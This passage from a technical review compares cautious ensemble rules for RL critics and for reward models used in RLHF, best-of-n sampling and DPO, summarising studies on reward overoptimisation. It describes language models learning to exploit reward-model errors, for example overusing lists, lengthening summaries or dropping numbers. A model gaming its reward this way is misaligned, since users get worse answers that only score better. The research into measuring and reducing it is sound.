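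Two details make the size of the gain uncertain. The reported scores are averages of the best scores the agents reached, which can favour a method whose performance fluctuates. In the published algorithm, the actor can also be trained on the mean of the critics' estimates, whereas SAC trains its actor on the minimum. If the tested version used the mean, some of the improvement over SAC may come from a less cautious actor instead of a more cautious target.

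### Signals, costs and failures compared

For TOP, GPL and VPL, the table lists the increase in computing time that Nauman and colleagues measured over 2,000 runs of each.

| Method | Signal | What it adjusts | Extra cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TQC | spread of predicted returns | size of the cut from the top quantiles; the fraction is fixed | critics that predict distributions | treats real randomness as error |
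| AdaEQ | estimates compared with returns | number of critics in the minimum | collecting and scoring returns | noisy, outdated returns; coarse steps |
| TOP | change in return between episodes | choice between two levels of caution | 0.1–0.3% more time | credits caution for unrelated changes |
| Realistic Actor-Critic | none | trains policies for many β at once | one network must learn many policies | leaves open which policy should act |
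| GPL | average gap between target and estimate | β in target and actor | 0.3–0.5% more time | misses bias that the critics have absorbed |
| VPL | squared gap on held-out steps | β in target and actor | 3.5–3.8% more time; 1 step in 32 held out | same as GPL; loses data in short runs |
| AEA | share of estimates above their targets | separate weights for target and actor | two extra numbers and pairwise comparisons | ignores the size of errors; weights move in opposition |
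| Ensemble Std | critics' standard deviation | size of the penalty; α is fixed | negligible | cannot detect underestimation |

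## Cautious ensembles of reward models for language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers to a prompt, and a network called a reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. Developers then use the score in place of human judgement. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an algorithm such as PPO trains the language model to earn higher scores. To keep the new model close to the original, the algorithm also subtracts a penalty from the score, equal to a coefficient times the new model's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original.

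Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates. If the scores of 12,500 equally good answers had independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score would be about 3.9 standard deviations too high. Further optimisation can raise the score while making the answers worse, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking. As with critics, developers can train several reward models and use the mean of their scores, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

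### A penalty that doesn't accumulate

Reward models score finished answers and learn from human comparisons rather than from their own later estimates, so they don't bootstrap. PPO trains a value network, but the penalised score enters each answer's return only once. With five reward models whose errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the minimum score is 1.16σ too low on average, and further training doesn't multiply that error. In a critic's shared target with $\gamma=0.99$, the same penalty would accumulate to about 115σ.

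The minimum still falls as the ensemble grows but, as with critics, lowering every answer's score equally does no harm. Noise in the ranking is a bigger concern. With five models, the error of the mean has a standard deviation of 0.45σ and the error of the minimum 0.67σ. With ten, the standard deviations are 0.32σ and 0.59σ. If the models disagree equally about every answer, the minimum ranks the answers more noisily than the mean does, and its disadvantage grows with the ensemble. The minimum can help only if the models disagree more about the answers they overrate.

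Offline learning is the closer comparison in one respect. The language model keeps writing new answers during training, but usually nobody grades them, so there is no new data to correct the reward models.

### The first tests of cautious rules

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion weights in place of human judges. It labelled pairs of answers, and much smaller reward models learned from the labels. The researchers treated the large model's score as the truth, so they could check any answer against it. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. Each ensemble had five models that started from the same pretrained network and differed only in their random seeds.

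They compared the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a variance penalty, $\mu-\lambda s^2$. The penalized mean is a lower confidence bound, $\mu-\beta s$, with $\beta=\lambda s$, so it becomes more cautious as disagreement grows. With their preferred setting of $\lambda=0.5$, $\beta$ is 0.1 for an answer with $s=0.2$ and 1 for an answer with $s=2$.

In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all beat a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Of the three rules, only the mean eventually overoptimised with noisy labels. The final differences between the rules were small, however. With 44-million-weight reward models and noisy labels, the chosen answers beat a single model's choices 57.8% of the time for the mean, 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty.

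Caution made more difference with PPO. With the smallest reward models (7 million weights), the win rates were 50.8%, 57.9% and 59.0%. The cautious rules stopped overoptimisation when combined with a KL coefficient of 0.01, but not by themselves. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered its performance.

The reward models' disagreement also supported the case for caution. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimised the mean score, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty. Training on the mean therefore moved the language model towards answers on which the reward models disagreed.

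Coste and colleagues varied the number of models and the weight $\lambda$ separately. Performance differed noticeably between three models and four but was usually similar with four and five, and most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked well. These results are reassuring about small ensembles but provide little evidence about large ones, since going from three models to five raises the minimum's expected penalty only from 0.85σ to 1.16σ.

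### Setting caution separately from ensemble size

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three rules from one formula. For scores $R_1,\dots,R_N$, it is

$$\tilde r = -\tau\,\ln\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-R_i/\tau}\Big).$$

The derivation uses an adversary who can put extra weight on the models with low scores, subject to a regularizer proportional to $\tau$. A very large $\tau$ keeps the weights equal, so the result is the mean, while a $\tau$ close to zero lets all the weight go to the lowest score. In between, normally distributed scores give roughly $\mu-s^2/(2\tau)$, which is the variance penalty with $\lambda=1/(2\tau)$. For a fixed $\tau$, the expected penalty approaches $\sigma^2/(2\tau)$ as the ensemble grows, whereas the penalty from taking the minimum has no upper limit.

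The variance penalty is a poor substitute for the full formula when $\tau$ is small. If eight of ten models score an answer at 2 and the other two score it at −1, the mean is 1.4 and the minimum is −1. With $\tau=0.1$, the full formula gives −0.84, but the variance penalty gives −5.8, far below any model's score.

Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $\tau$ equal to the KL coefficient, which would leave no weight to tune. With the KL coefficient of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, $\lambda$ would be 50, a hundred times the value they used. This would also magnify noise, because a variance estimated from five scores has a typical relative error of 71%. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two coefficients need not match, and their paper is purely theoretical.

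In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a method that also sets caution separately from the number of models. Their reward models score each step of a solution by estimating the chance that it will lead to a correct answer. The method averages the ensemble's estimates, giving more weight to reliable members and, through a factor $e^{-r/\tau}$, to low estimates $r$. On reasoning problems that include images, it gave more accurate estimates and improved test-time scaling, in which a language model uses extra computation on each problem, for example by writing several solutions and choosing one. These overall results reflect both kinds of weighting, so they don't isolate the effect of the caution.

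### Errors that all the models share

Qiao and colleagues also identified an error that adding ensemble members won't remove. The training labels for such reward models often come from a strong language model that finishes each partial solution. A weaker language model is less likely to finish the same solution correctly, so if one is used later, every member of the ensemble tends to overestimate its chance of success.

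Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining to ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five networks from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Comparisons between answers leave the overall level of a model's scores undetermined, so a model whose scores ran low could supply the ensemble's minimum for every answer. To give the models a common level, they added a training term that pulled the scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

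The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining chose different answers from the same 16 candidates more than half the time, both for summaries of Reddit posts and for helpful dialogue. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the chosen answer higher than one from the original language model. The models in each ensemble had different pretraining, and the system chose each summary from 64 candidates and each dialogue answer from 32.

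| Task and size of reward model | Single model | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 85.0% | 84.7% | 84.1% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 74.1% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 79.2% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
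| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.2% |

The minimum beat the mean only with the smallest models on summaries, and elsewhere it did worse by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points. This loss is mild compared with the collapse of ten-critic SAC-N on Ant. The difference fits the view that critics do badly mainly because their penalties accumulate, but the support is indirect because the two settings differ in many other ways.

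Reinforcement learning optimized harder against the reward models, and its results showed when caution helps. The next table gives the larger model's scores for dialogue, with the smallest reward models and a weak KL penalty.

| Ensemble | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Five models, same pretraining | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Five models, different pretraining | 1.22 | 0.64 |

A single reward model scored −0.35. Combining the models' scores cautiously helped a little when the models had the same pretraining, as in Coste and colleagues' ensembles, and hurt when their pretraining differed. Using different pretraining mattered much more than the choice of rule for combining scores.

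Even these more varied ensembles had shared weaknesses. After training for helpfulness, about half the answers contained lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. Training for better summaries doubled their length. When the aim was factual accuracy, the summaries became short and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble gave these habits high scores, so neither taking the minimum score nor penalizing disagreement could discourage them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) formalizes this result. As an ensemble grows, training on its average score approaches the best policy for the true reward if the models are unbiased, but the best policy for the biased reward if they share a bias.

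### An audit of five evaluators

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) compared six rules for using five reward models. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and each rule picked the solution with the highest combined score. The researchers tuned the rules on some of the problems and kept 120 for the final test.

| Rule | Share of chosen solutions that were correct |
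|---|---|
| Best single model | 7.5% |
| CARE, a method that tries to model shared errors | 9.2% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Mean minus a disagreement penalty | 10.8% |
| Weights based on the covariance of errors | 10.8% |

No rule was reliably better than the mean. The mean and the minimum differed by one problem out of 120, so the test couldn't have detected a modest advantage for either. Only 3% of the language model's attempts were correct, and for 59% of the problems, none of its 32 attempts was correct.

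The rules differed more in how far they overstated the quality of the solutions they chose. The best single model overstated it by 0.104 more than the mean did, on the audit's standardised scale. Only the covariance weights did no worse than the mean. The scores were centred, so a rule could not reduce its measured overstatement by lowering every solution's score equally.

Using five models instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points, averaged over all the single models, and cut the overstatement by 0.107. In a separate audit, a panel of four models from three families averaged out errors only about as well as 1.5 independent models would. That figure may be too low because Afrin and Shihab measured quality in that audit with another reward model, whose errors would look like errors shared by the whole panel.

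Reward models' scores alone provably can't reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose every model gives long solutions 2 extra points. The scores would be the same if long solutions really were 2 points better, so only outside evidence, such as a check of the final answer, can distinguish the two cases. Critics have an advantage over reward models here, because an online agent eventually collects real rewards.

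### Ensembles without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. The ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one acts as an implicit reward. Barla and colleagues' ensemble method for DPO, PEPO, divides the preference data into $L$ parts and trains a version of the language model on each. Apart from a correction for each prompt, an answer's final probability is proportional to the lowest probability that any version gives it.

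To generate an answer exactly, the system draws one from a single version and keeps it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any version gives that answer, divided by the probability the chosen version gives it. If the system rejects the answer, it draws again. Suppose two versions give three possible answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The lowest values add up to 0.6, so 40% of draws fail. Adding a third version with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 lowers the sum to 0.4, so 60% fail. A larger ensemble doesn't make every answer look worse, because the lowest values are rescaled to add up to 1, but it does slow generation because more draws fail.

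Barla and colleagues found that using the minimum could be too conservative and reject a very large share of answers. Their alternative subtracts $\eta$ times the standard deviation of the probabilities from the mean. A weight of 0.1 worked better than the theoretical $\sqrt{L-1}$, which is 1.41 for three versions. The theoretical weight couldn't have solved the rejection problem, because it guarantees a value no higher than the minimum. For the first answer in the example, the minimum is 0.20, the theoretical weight gives 0.19, and a weight of 0.1 gives 0.42. The weight of 0.1 therefore succeeded partly because of speed. It also offers little guidance on $\beta$ for critics, because it applies to probabilities.

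The experiments also varied the ensemble size $L$. An ensemble of two was enough to prevent overoptimisation in two language models with 7 billion weights, and an ensemble of three was enough in one with 8 billion. Larger ensembles did worse in both 7-billion-weight models. In a toy problem with 20 possible answers, an ensemble of three learned fastest, whereas the theorem would require 32 for a 5% chance of failure.

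Barla and colleagues attribute this to dividing the data, which leaves each reward model fewer comparisons to learn from, although it resembles over-pessimism that grows with the ensemble. Lan and colleagues' analysis of Maxmin Q-learning involved the same trade-off between the number of estimators and the data each one gets. Training every reward model on all the comparisons would show whether taking the minimum is also harmful.
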